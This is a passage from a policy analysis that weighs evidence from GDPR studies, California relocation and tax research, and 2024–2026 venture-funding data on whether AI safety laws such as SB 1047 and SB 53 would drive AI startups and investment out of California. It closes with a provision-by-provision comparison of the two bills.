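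One cause they proposed does apply to exempt companies. Many European startups depended on Apple, Google or Facebook, and had to wait for those companies to decide how to comply. A startup that built its product on Meta's or OpenAI's models might have faced a similar wait under SB 1047, whether it was in California or Texas.

### Apps, patents and the EU's AI Act

Another study of the GDPR found even larger effects. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after enforcement began.

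Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, objected that the study had no control group and lacked a key variable, so it had probably overestimated how many apps the law removed. They thought other causes, such as Google removing apps that break its own rules, might explain the disappearances better. The lack of a control group also weakens the finding that new apps fell by half, although the fall is large enough that the law may well have caused some of it.

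The app study covers withdrawal, where developers pull an app, and deterrence, where they never build one. It therefore supports Engine's warning that developers might do something else instead, but it provides little evidence about whether they would leave California. It also concerns a law that covered one-person developers, who would have had no duties under SB 1047.

The GDPR may have helped some startups. Investment in European companies working on privacy and data security rose by 50 percent after the law took effect, according to *Academic report*, a news item from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. SB 1047 might likewise have created business for companies that test and audit AI models, and many of their customers would have been in San Francisco.

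Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, viewed European rules much more favorably. They used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to examine the GDPR, the EU's climate program and its AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates both AI models and particular uses of AI. Patenting in the EU did not decline in absolute terms after any of them, and AI patenting did better there than in the United States. The EU's privacy patents fell relative to other countries, but the number of high-quality ones rose. Tomić and Dragičević attributed only about 2 percent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to stricter regulation.

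These findings are consistent with the venture studies, because a startup can lose its funding without any change in the number of patents. Large companies file many patents, while AI startups often keep their methods secret. Patenting didn't decline in absolute terms, but it might have grown faster without the laws. The AI Act is also too recent for patent data to show much about its effects in force. The results are better evidence against a general collapse of European innovation than against harm to startups.

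Investors' first reaction to the AI Act was also mixed. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, examined share prices around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the law. Companies that combined a large presence in the EU with rapid hiring for AI earned higher returns than others. The paper attributes this to their experience with European rules, which it says makes the next law easier to obey.

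By the same reasoning, a large developer in San Francisco might have gained an advantage over rivals less used to California's rules. But the finding is about which companies did better than others, so it doesn't show that the AI Act made the whole industry more valuable. Share prices also provide no direct evidence about startups, whose shares aren't publicly traded.

Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a 2025 survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation, mostly because of data handling and safety checks. Another 60 percent said they had not. Those rules applied to the developers' own products, whereas SB 1047 would have required no safety checks from a company that trained only small models, so most of this burden would not have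 arisen under the bill.

### California's privacy law

California's 2018 privacy law, which Wiener used as an example, took effect in January 2020. It resembles SB 1047 more closely than the GDPR does because it exempts many small companies. According to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *The California Consumer Privacy Act* (2019), it applies to businesses with at least $25 million in revenue. It also covers some smaller businesses that handle or sell a lot of personal data.

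No one seems to have studied venture investment after this law, although such a study would offer the most useful comparison for SB 1047. A researcher would now have trouble separating the law's impact from that of the pandemic, which closed offices across the state less than three months after the law took effect, and from the nationwide surge in venture funding that followed.

*Consumer Privacy and Value of Consumer Data* examined how the California Consumer Privacy Act affected companies with voice-AI products, which need large amounts of speech and other personal data. After the law took effect, these companies earned lower returns on their assets than others in their industries. Those with small customer bases did worst because they had relied on buying data and couldn't collect enough themselves.

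Opponents of SB 1047 expected this kind of indirect harm. But the study measured profitability and did not find that anyone had left California. Wiener was right that the predicted exodus hadn't happened, but he could not have shown that the privacy law hadn't reduced investment in the state.

### How often companies leave California

The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), a nonpartisan research organization, has studied company moves for about two decades. Its researchers track individual workplaces in commercial business records, so they can tell whether a company moved or closed.

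Moves to other states accounted for 1.7 percent of the jobs lost at California workplaces from 1992 to 2006, according to PPIC's *Business Relocation and Homegrown Jobs, 1992–2006*. Closures accounted for 65.1 percent and cuts at workplaces that stayed open for 33.3 percent. Nationally, moves between states accounted for 2 percent of lost jobs. In an earlier study, PPIC calculated that California would take a decade to lose 1 percent of its jobs to such moves.

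PPIC found that relocation was a very small part of job changes in every industry. AI companies pay well, and industries that pay well are more mobile, but PPIC found that those industries were also more likely to move into California.

Departures have since increased. Bohn, Neumark and colleagues (2025), in *Are Company Headquarters Leaving California?*, counted about 240 headquarters leaving in 2011 and more than 400 in 2021. Arrivals fell from almost 230 to just under 200. The yearly net loss therefore grew from roughly 10 headquarters to more than 200. Over the whole period the state lost 1,250 on balance, or 2.3 percent of the more than 53,000 it started with, and about 83,200 headquarters jobs. (These are the figures as PPIC corrected them in July 2026.)

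The companies that left tended to go to states with lower taxes and less regulation, as opponents of SB 1047 would expect. But New York was among the main destinations, along with Texas and Florida, and many of the states that attracted companies also have cheaper housing. California's tax and regulatory burden had barely changed by the usual measures, while most other states had reduced theirs. Bohn and colleagues thought this difference might explain the rise in departures. Their data can't show how many departures a single new law would cause.

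Moves were still rare compared with openings and closings. In the same period, companies opened 23,800 new headquarters in California and closed 16,500. Companies that moved their headquarters away usually kept other offices in the state and did not cut jobs there faster than companies that stayed. There is no sign of an overall loss among the largest companies. California had 69 S&P 500 headquarters in 2026, up from 67 a decade earlier, according to University of California, Los Angeles, figures quoted by Claremont McKenna College, though that count also changes when companies join or leave the index.

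These studies are more useful for judging relocation than diversion, because a count of departures leaves out companies founded elsewhere. The headquarters study probably also misses many very young companies, since 53,000 is a small fraction of the state's businesses, and it ends in 2021, before the AI boom. Still, if "most startups" had to relocate, as some predicted in 2024, that would be unprecedented in California's records, where fewer than 1 in 100 headquarters left even in 2021.

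### Taxes and star scientists

Taxes are easier to study than safety laws because economists can measure exactly how much a tax costs. *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017) examined how differences in state taxes affected where inventors with exceptionally many patents lived. It is the best evidence that highly skilled people move for money.

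In the long run, moves changed by 1.8 percent for each 1 percent change in what a person keeps after personal income tax, and by 1.9 percent for each 1 percent change in what a company keeps after corporate income tax. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2015), describing an early version of the study, noted that the moves came after the tax changes and not before, which suggests that the taxes caused them.

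The elasticity of 1.8 applies to the number of people who move, which is small, so even a large elasticity can mean a small change in a state's total. Suppose a state has 10,000 star scientists, and 100 leave and 100 arrive each year. If their after-tax income fell by 1 percent relative to other states, about 102 would leave and 98 would arrive. The state would lose about 4 scientists a year, or 0.4 percent of its original 10,000 over a decade. If their income fell by 5 percent, it would lose about 2 percent over the same period.

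Moretti and Wilson's result on corporate tax bears directly on the dispute between Wiener and a16z. Some states tax a company according to how much it sells there, and others also consider where its employees work. Moretti and Wilson found that corporate taxes had no effect on scientists' moves in states that relied only or mainly on sales. A company in such a state would save little or no corporate tax by moving its laboratory.

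Wiener said SB 1047 would apply to any developer selling in California. That would have made it resemble a tax on sales, and this research suggests few people would have moved because of it. a16z said it would apply only to training within the state, which would have made it resemble a tax on working there. The hypothetical small developer in the earlier comparison paid its 200 employees $80 million a year and spent $5 million on compliance, which on a16z's reading is equivalent to a 6 percent pay cut. With an elasticity of 1.8, departures would rise by about 11 percent, compared with 3 percent for the large developer.

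The tax studies are only a rough guide, because companies may respond differently from individual scientists, and compliance can bring delay and legal risk as well as expense. They give no reason to expect an exempt startup to move.

### The effect to expect from SB 1047

The European studies allow a rough estimate of how SB 1047 would have affected the number of venture deals in Californian AI companies. The table starts from the 26.1 percent fall after the GDPR and varies which companies would have been affected that strongly. It assumes that the bill covered 3.2 percent of companies, which is certainly too high. That figure is the share of American venture deals above $100 million in 2025.

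| Whose investors react as they did to the GDPR | Fall in the number of deals |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | None |
| Those of covered companies | 0.8% |
| Those of covered companies and one in ten exempt companies | 3.4% |
| Those of every AI company | 26.1% |

The most reasonable expectation was a fall of between zero and about 3 percent. The fall in the last row would have happened only if nearly all investors had treated exempt startups as if the law covered them, and had kept doing so after the state left those startups alone. The third row allows for some investors who believed the warnings or worried about losing access to open-weight models. Investors can switch from San Francisco to Austin more easily than from Berlin to Boston, so a given cost might have had a larger effect than in Europe. Even if the effect were twice as large, the third row would show a fall of about 7 percent.

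NVCA counted about 850 California AI startups that raised money in 2024, so a loss of 3.4 percent would have been about 29 startups. Nobody could distinguish a change that small from ordinary variation in the yearly totals.

Relocation would have been even harder to detect. At the 2021 rate, about 7.5 of every 1,000 headquarters left California in a year. An 11 percent increase would raise that to 8.4. If the bill had covered ten California developers, each as small as the one in the example, the chance of even one extra departure in a decade would have been less than one in ten.

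The amount of money invested is much harder to predict than the number of deals or departures, because a few companies raise most of it. If a developer that raised 10 percent of California's AI funding had moved to Texas, California would have lost that 10 percent, but its number of deals would hardly have changed.

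## Investment in California AI companies since the veto

Venture investment in California has grown sharply since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Companies in the state raised $191 billion in 2025, more than companies nationwide raised in 2023, and over $335 billion in the first half of 2026. But California's share of the number of American deals has barely changed, and a few AI companies received most of the additional money. This growth also doesn't show what would have happened under SB 1047, because the bill never took effect.

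### California's share of dollars and deals

PitchBook, a private investment data company, publishes the standard figures with NVCA. They credit each funding round to the location of the funded company's headquarters. Axios took California's shares for 2023 to 2025 from their data. The national totals below come from their quarterly *Venture Monitor* (2026), except the total to September 2026, which comes from *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026).

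| Period | US venture investment | AI companies' share of US dollars | California's share of US dollars | California's share of US deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $166 billion | 42% | 46.9% | 29.1% |
| 2024 | $215 billion | 54% | 54.2% | 31.7% |
| 2025 | $319 billion | 65% | 62% | 31.5% |
| January to June 2026 | $413 billion | 86% | About 81% | — |
| April to June 2026 only | $144 billion | — | At least 75% | At least 27% |
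| January to September 2026 | $516 billion | 83% | At least 71% | — |

California's shares for 2026 are calculated from several reports. The 81 percent figure is based on the $335 billion that the Los Angeles Times reported for the first half of the year, as quoted in Slashdot's *Billionaire Exodus?*. The figures for April to June cover only the Bay Area and Los Angeles, not San Diego or elsewhere in the state. The 71 percent figure is calculated as if Californian companies raised nothing after August 20, when their total for the year was $366 billion, so the true share is almost certainly higher.

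California's share of dollars rose by 15 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, while its share of deals rose by 2.4 points. These gains look larger because 2023 was a weak year for the state. In 2015 California had 47.2 percent of the dollars and 32.5 percent of the deals, so its share of deals was slightly lower in 2025 than a decade earlier. California still had far more deals than any other state in 2025. New York had 13.3 percent, and Massachusetts and Texas each had less than 6 percent.

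The recovery from 2023 began before the veto, and before most investors had heard of SB 1047. Among startups that use Carta's software to keep track of their shareholders, those in California raised 37.9 percent of the money in the first quarter of 2023 and 59.25 percent a year later, according to Carta's *California dominated the VC map in Q1*. The share of Texas fell from 10.19 to 2.32 percent. Wiener introduced the bill in the middle of the later quarter, and the public fight over it started in May, so neither the bill nor the veto can explain the change. A single quarter's share is also weak evidence of a trend, since California's moved 21 points in a year.

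California gained ground in 2024, even though SB 1047 was pending for almost eight months of the year. If the prospect of the law had frightened many investors, some of the damage might have appeared that year. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because investors may have expected a veto or further amendments, and the last quarter came after the veto.

The boom slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Bishop (2026), in *Rocket fuel*, reported that national funding was 40 percent lower than in the second quarter. Subtracting the first-half total from the total through September gives a smaller drop, about 29 percent, probably because PitchBook has since added deals to the earlier quarters. Seattle-area startups still raised $3.5 billion, their highest quarterly total in at least a decade, because of large rounds for companies such as the rocket maker Stoke Space and the fusion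 developer Helion. Seattle's share of American venture dollars rose from about 1 percent to between 3 and 4 percent in three months.

### The $366 billion record

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that California companies had raised about $366 billion since January, nearly double the state's record for a full year. That was more than three times the total for companies in the other 49 states, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Fuel California's Record-Setting Investment Surge* (2026), PYMNTS's summary of the story. More than 4,000 California startups had received funding.

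The number quickly became part of a political argument. Newsom's office promoted it as a sign of the state's economic dominance, according to a summary by Newsroom America. Bolt (2026), in *California Leads the Nation in Startup Investment*, an article for the conservative site Townhall, credited entrepreneurs instead of the governor. GovTech's *Billionaire Tax Threat Hasn’t Stifled Venture Capital Investment* contrasted it with warnings that a proposed tax on billionaires would drive the rich out of California. It also put the state's share of American venture capital at around 90 percent, but said that California raised three times as much as all other states combined, which would make its share 75 percent.

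OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and Anthropic raised $95 billion in two rounds. Their combined $217 billion was 59 percent of the state's record total, somewhat more than the half that the Journal reported. Other Californian companies raised about $149 billion, compared with at most $122 billion for companies in all other states. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, California's share would therefore still have been at least 55 percent, about the same as in 2024.

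The first quarter of 2026 was the most lopsided. American companies raised $267.2 billion, more than in any full year except 2021 and 2025, according to GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records*. Five deals, for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks, made up 73 percent of that total, according to PitchBook-NVCA figures in *资本即产能* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. At least four of the five companies have their headquarters in the Bay Area, so decisions by a few boards could have moved California's share of that quarter's investment by tens of percentage points.

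### How one round changes the Bay Area's share

In the second quarter, one round made most of the difference. The table uses the figures for individual metropolitan areas in the *Venture Monitor*.

| Measure, April to June 2026 | Bay Area | United States | Bay Area's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dollars | $98.6 billion | $143.8 billion | 69% |
| Without the part of Anthropic's round that investors had promised earlier | $83.6 billion | $128.8 billion | 65% |
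| Without any of Anthropic's round | $33.6 billion | $78.8 billion | 43% |
| Number of deals | 761 | 3,653 | 21% |

Anthropic announced a $65 billion round in May, but PitchBook-NVCA noted that investors had already committed $15 billion of it. Large AI companies often raise money in installments or count earlier commitments in a new round. The date and size of such a round can therefore depend as much on when the company chooses to announce it as on when investors decided to invest.

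Leaving out only Anthropic isn't quite fair to the Bay Area. In *Bay Area Startups Raised 154 Billion in 2025 Alone*, Walker argued that anyone comparing cities around the world who removes the Bay Area's three largest companies should also remove the three largest from every other city. Six other American companies raised at least $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. One of them was Anduril, a weapons maker based in Southern California, whose round is still in the national total used to calculate the 43 percent.

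Excluding Anthropic's deals, the Bay Area's other 760 deals averaged $44 million, compared with $22 million in New York City and $15 million in Austin. The region's high share of dollars therefore doesn't come from Anthropic alone, but dollars are still a poor measure of how many startups chose to be there.

Most startups have not shared in the boom. Rounds under $100 million totaled about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026. Their share of American venture dollars fell from 43.8 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent by the first half of 2026 because larger rounds grew so much. NVCA described the 2025 market as an ordinary one of about $105 billion with a $215 billion AI boom on top. Warnings about SB 1047 mostly concerned companies in the ordinary market, and California's total could double without those companies raising any more money.

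Location also matters less in early funding rounds. By mid-2026, companies outside the Bay Area, New York, Los Angeles and Boston were getting 39.6 percent of the money in pre-seed and seed rounds, but only 3.2 percent at the latest stage of venture funding.

### Funding for AI companies

The state totals include some companies that have little to do with AI. Hadrian, a defense manufacturer, raised $1.37 billion in 2026, and the shopping platform Whatnot raised $545 million, as PYMNTS noted. Figures for AI companies alone show even greater concentration.

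Crunchbase, another investment database, counted $211 billion of venture funding for AI companies worldwide in 2025. Bay Area companies received $126 billion, or 60 percent, but accounted for only 22 percent of the deals, according to The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025*. Of that $126 billion, $113 billion went to 92 companies that raised rounds of $100 million or more. AI companies raised 81 percent of the region's startup funding, up 11 percentage points from 2024.

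Encina Advisors had put the Bay Area's share of the world's AI deals at 16.6 percent in 2023. If the two counts are comparable, the region became more popular with AI startups of all sizes, not just the largest ones. They may not be comparable, because each database defines an AI company differently. For 2025, PitchBook counted $209 billion of AI investment in the United States, while Crunchbase's figures imply about $167 billion. That $42 billion gap is larger than any effect SB 1047 could plausibly have had on startups.

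By Crunchbase's count, about three quarters of American AI funding went to the Bay Area in 2025. *Ranking the top startup ecosystems of 2025* (Dowd, 2026) reports that Bay Area startups raised a smaller share, 53.4 percent, of the AI funding that went to Carta's customers. Carta recorded only $39.9 billion for Bay Area startups in all industries, compared with the $154 billion that Walker cited, so its data probably leave out several of the largest AI developers. The 53.4 percent may therefore be a better guide to where an ordinary AI startup raises money. Austin, where Californian founders often threaten to move, ranked fifth with 3.3 percent.

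### Money for new startups

Pre-seed funding is the closest available measure of whether founders are choosing to start companies outside California, because it goes to people who have just decided where to start. Carta's *Six ways the map of U.S. pre-seed funding shifted* compared this funding in the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

| Place | Pre-seed funding, April to June 2025 | Pre-seed funding, April to June 2026 | Share of US total, 2025 | Share of US total, 2026 |
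|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion | 42.9% | 52% |
| Bay Area | About $770 million | $1.26 billion | About 27% | About 45% |
| New York State | $417 million | $243 million | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Austin | $43 million | $227 million | About 1.5% | About 8% |

(Carta put the national total for the second quarter of 2026 at $3.19 billion, but its percentages imply about $2.8 billion. The approximate shares in the table use the smaller number.)

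Austin's total grew about fivefold, the strongest evidence in these figures that Texas is attracting new startups. Texas also overtook New York as the second-largest state for pre-seed funding. But California's share grew too, and the Bay Area gained about $490 million, compared with $184 million for Austin. The declines were mostly in the Northeast. There is no sign that Austin grew by drawing startups away from the Bay Area, although some Austin founders might have chosen San Francisco if Austin had been less attractive.

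These are shares of dollars, so they may not reflect the number of new companies. Austin's additional $184 million would represent about 670 more rounds at the average size of $276,000, but a dozen rounds of $15 million would add nearly as much. Similarly, California's pre-seed funding grew by about 25 percent, but the average American round grew by 27 percent. If Californian rounds grew as much as the average, their number didn't increase.

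All of California's growth was in the Bay Area. Pre-seed funding in the rest of the state fell from about $430 million to $240 million, even though San Diego's rose from $11.7 million to $60.1 million. A law that made California less attractive should have affected startups in Los Angeles as well as San Francisco, so the difference between the regions suggests that founders were responding to something local. One explanation, from PitchBook-NVCA, is that the few people able to build the most advanced AI are clustered on the West Coast, particularly in the Bay Area, and capital follows them.

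PitchBook estimated that 5,674 startups nationwide raised their first funding in the first half of 2026, and expected a record of more than 10,000 for the year. AI tools have made software cheaper to build, and founders can use an existing model instead of training one. The financing figures make it unlikely that fear of state AI laws was causing a general fall in the number of new companies, though the number might have grown faster without that fear.

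Robbins (2026) reported in December, in *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge*, that New York had overtaken the Bay Area in funds closed by emerging managers (newer venture firms) for the first time in 20 years. This figure reflects where investors set up their firms, not which companies they fund. Californian investors backed companies in every state in 2025, according to NVCA, and a New York firm can just as easily invest in San Francisco. The article's headline also suggests that AI, not regulation, made San Francisco less welcoming to small funds. Still, if new investors keep choosing New York, some of the founders they know may eventually choose it too.

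### What the investment figures cannot show

SB 1047 never became law, so changes in investment since September 2024 cannot directly show whether its opponents' predictions were right.

Even if Newsom had signed the bill, its effect would probably have been too small to see in these totals. If half of California's 4,846 venture deals in 2025 were in AI companies, and the law had prevented 3.4 percent of those AI deals (the upper end of the earlier estimate), California would have lost about 82 deals. Its share of American deals would have fallen from 31.6 to 31.2 percent. By comparison, its share rose 2.6 points between 2023 and 2024 for unrelated reasons.

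An exodus would have been easier to detect. If AI deals in California had fallen by 26.1 percent, as European deals did after the GDPR, the state would have lost about 630 of them. If all of those startups had raised money in other states instead, California's share would have dropped to about 27 percent, well below its 2023 level. The annual figures could therefore have tested the most dramatic forecasts, but not the more modest warnings from groups such as Engine.

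Dollar totals are even less sensitive. If ordinary Californian startups raise about a third of the money in American rounds under $100 million, they raised about $35 billion in 2025. A law that cost them a tenth of that would have reduced the state's total by $3.5 billion, a serious loss for hundreds of companies but only about 5 percent of what Anthropic raised in May 2026.

The totals also show little about where companies spend the money. When Anthropic raises $65 billion, PitchBook credits all of it to San Francisco, though Anthropic will spend much of it on computing in data centers elsewhere. NVCA expected states to compete for more than $100 billion a year in data center construction through 2028. Large cloud companies also invest in AI developers that then pay them for computing, and that money may never reach anyone in California. NVCA estimated that this circular investment made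 up about 30 percent of AI investment in 2025.

California's venture total would not have changed if developers had avoided SB 1047 by renting chips in another state. It also would not reflect a company's decision to keep its headquarters in San Francisco but do all its new hiring in Austin.

Deal databases do not show deterred activity, such as startups that founders decided not to start or models that developers decided not to build. Their records of diverted activity are misleading, because an engineer who leaves a job in Palo Alto to found a company in Austin appears as a Texan founder. PitchBook does not record what the engineer would have done under different laws.

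California's share of venture capital will soon become harder to interpret, too. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially to list on the stock market, and xAI is already part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. Listed companies no longer raise venture capital, so once OpenAI and Anthropic list, California's share may fall sharply even if no company leaves the state. That fall could be mistaken for the effect of a California law.

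### Whether the veto saved the boom

Opponents of SB 1047 can reply that California boomed because Newsom vetoed the bill. The investment figures don't contradict this, so supporters can't cite the $366 billion as proof that the bill would have been harmless.

But anyone who makes this reply accepts that California remained the best place in the world to raise money for an AI company, despite the taxes, housing costs and existing regulations that business groups had complained about for years. a16z had blamed earlier government decisions for pushing technology companies out of the state, yet investors then put more money into Californian companies than ever while those decisions were still in force. Whatever keeps AI companies in California is evidently strong enough to outweigh many disadvantages, so a law would have had to add a very large one to drive them out.

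The reply also means that the period since the veto cannot be used as evidence that the prediction was right. If the veto prevented the harm, there is no harm to observe, so the case for an exodus rests on the same arguments as in 2024.

Investment since the veto doesn't show whether SB 1047 would have ended the boom, slowed it slightly or made no difference. The effect on total investment would have depended mainly on OpenAI and Anthropic. If compliance had cost Anthropic $20 million a year, the figure used earlier for a large developer, that would have equaled 0.03 percent of the money it raised in May 2026. Investors who valued the company at $965 billion would have been very unlikely to withdraw over that amount, though the uncapped damages might have worried them more.

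The timing also fits the reply poorly. California's share of venture dollars was already rising strongly in early 2024, so the veto can at most have allowed that trend to continue. If SB 1047 had been holding investors back, investment should have dipped while the bill's fate was uncertain and rebounded in the following months. The annual figures are too coarse to show either change. Weekly data might, because the uncertainty was greatest in September 2024, between the bill's passage and the veto.

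A researcher could still look for such a dip by comparing new AI deals in California and other states week by week, but the test would be weak. Investors take weeks or months to complete a deal, so many of the rounds announced that September reflected decisions from the spring or early summer. Founders could also have postponed an announcement without changing their plans. A large dip would be interesting evidence for the opponents, but finding none would not prove much.

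### A comparison that could isolate a law's effect

To measure the effect of an AI law that is in force, a researcher needs to estimate how many startups California would have had without it. Economists can do this with a triple difference, which compares California before and after the law, California with other states, and AI companies with other startups. The comparison with other states accounts for the growth of AI investment everywhere, and the comparison with other startups accounts for any gains or losses California is seeing across all industries.

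The following example uses invented numbers of first funding rounds in the two years before and after a law takes effect.

| | Before the law | After the law | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI startups in California | 1,000 | 1,600 | 60% |
| AI startups in other states | 2,000 | 3,000 | 50% |
| Other startups in California | 2,000 | 2,200 | 10% |
| Other startups in other states | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0% |

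AI startups grew by 50 percent in other states. Outside AI, California did 10 percent better than the rest of the country, so without the law its AI startups should have grown by a factor of

1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65,

from 1,000 rounds to 1,650. The actual number was 1,600. By this estimate the law cost California 50 startups, or 3 percent, even though its AI industry grew by 60 percent and outpaced every other state. Someone who looked only at the growth would have concluded that the law did no harm.

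The calculation makes the doubtful assumption that California has the same advantage in AI as in other industries. AI researchers are unusually concentrated in the Bay Area. If that concentration alone would have increased the number of AI startups in California by 80 percent, the state lost 200 startups to the law, not 50. If the Bay Area was becoming too expensive for small AI companies, the state may have lost none. The researcher would have to check whether the four groups had followed similar trends for several years before the law, and the swings of 2023 and 2024 suggest they had not.

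Comparing AI startups within California would avoid part of this problem, because the same boom and the same rents affect them all. If the law burdens only developers of very large models, it should most hurt startups that plan to train such models, followed by those that depend on open-weight models, and should hardly affect those that could easily switch between several suppliers. Very few startups plan to train very large models, however, so the estimate for that group would be imprecise.

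The number of first funding rounds is more informative than the total amount invested, because in a count one very large deal weighs no more than any other. A researcher should choose the measure before looking at the results, since there are so many databases and definitions that either side could easily find one to support its case. The researcher would also need to wait about a year for complete data, because small rounds often become public late.

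New York would be a poor comparison state because of its RAISE Act, but excluding it removes the country's second-largest startup market. A comparison with Texas would also exaggerate California's loss if startups moved there from California, which is the same problem as in the GDPR studies.

Tracking founders instead of deals would measure diversion more directly. A researcher could record where engineers who had worked at Bay Area AI companies later founded startups. If the share who left California rose from 10 percent before the law to 14 percent afterward, while the share among founders in other industries stayed the same, the law would be a plausible cause. The researcher could then interview the founders who left to find out whether they had been thinking of the law, taxes or house prices. Carta, PitchBook and the venture firms already hold much of the information such a study would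 need.

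## What happened after California enacted SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026. It is the closest thing to a test of the 2024 predictions because it regulates developers of the same very large models. But it omits most of the provisions that opponents of SB 1047 expected to drive companies away, so it can test only part of those predictions.

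### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of AI researchers and other experts how the state should regulate the largest models. The group reported in June 2025. In July, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had expanded SB 53, a bill he had introduced that January, to follow the group's principle of "trust, but verify". The bill would let developers decide how to manage the risks of their models but require them to publish their plans and report serious incidents. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode (formerly Encode Justice), also sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature floor analysis.

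Legislators narrowed the bill further that summer to answer its opponents. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the main changes removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

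The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, including the developer's own later fine-tuning |
| Money threshold | More than $100 million of computing | None for basic duties; more than $500 million in yearly revenue for the main ones |
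| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed, with a published transparency report |
| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Compliance with the developer's own plan |
| Derivatives | Original developer must guard against harm from them | No such duty |
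| Audits | Every year, by an independent auditor | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent, plus uncapped damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Changes to the computing threshold | By a state agency, from 2027 | Only by the legislature |
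| Large computing clusters | Operators must identify certain customers | No such duty |

SB 53 has two levels of duties. Any developer that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents. The developer also must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or retaliate against certain employees who report them. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

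A developer that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, must also publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects its models' weights and uses outside assessors. The company must also summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model, and normally report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks of models it uses internally. The law's civil penalties apply only to these larger companies.

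### Which warnings SB 53 can test

SB 53 kept some of the requirements that opponents of SB 1047 had complained about, mainly the published safety plan, the incident reports and the whistleblower protections. It dropped those that had prompted their most specific warnings. For example, Meta can publish the weights of a very large model without being responsible under SB 53 for what others do with them, although an injured person could still sue under ordinary negligence law. A startup that fine-tunes such a model has no duties under SB 53 unless its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

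SB 53's penalties are also far smaller. For a model that cost as much to train as Grok 4, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $49 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, roughly 2 percent of that, though penalties for several violations could add up.

Compliance should also be cheaper, because SB 53 sets no minimum amount of testing. The Future Society estimated that documentation and quality management under the draft European law would cost roughly $390,000. If SB 53's paperwork costs the same, that is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's full requirements. The added cost may be even lower, because the legislature noted in the law that the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily.

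SB 53 also imposes fewer duties on the kind of company that would have had the best reason to leave under SB 1047, a small, well-funded developer of very large models. The hypothetical developer in the earlier comparison, with 200 employees and $200 million in revenue, would have had all of SB 1047's duties but has only the basic ones under SB 53. So if no such company leaves because of SB 53, that is little evidence about what it would have done under SB 1047.

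SB 53 best tests the version of the prediction made by the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition, which objected to regulating models at all. If any such regulation were enough to send investment elsewhere, SB 53 should have done so. Instead, Californian companies raised a record amount in the first eight months after it took effect. They might have raised even more without the law, but the coalition had predicted that investment would leave, not that it would grow slightly more slowly.

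SB 53 did not settle whether developers could avoid the law's requirements by moving out of California. Like SB 1047, it defines developers by what they train, without specifying where they must be located or sell their products.

### How the warnings changed

Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, said SB 53 would put startups at a disadvantage, and that states should target harmful uses of AI instead of telling engineers how to build it. The firm had made the same objection to SB 1047, but it is harder to apply to SB 53, whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Few startups reach that level, and the law adds few costs that model developers could pass on to smaller startups.

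OpenAI's argument changed more. It had warned that SB 1047 would make engineers and entrepreneurs leave California, but a year later, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Newsom, mentioned departures only in passing. In it, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked the state to spare startups "a liability regime that pushes them out of California" and to exempt them from rules that large companies could bear more easily. SB 53 largely met both requests, since it created no liability for harm and exempted nearly all startups.

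Most of Lehane's letter was about duplicate requirements. He asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane wrote that OpenAI intended to sign the European code, which already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. OpenAI would then have had to do much of the same work wherever its offices were. SB 53 granted a narrower version of his request by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

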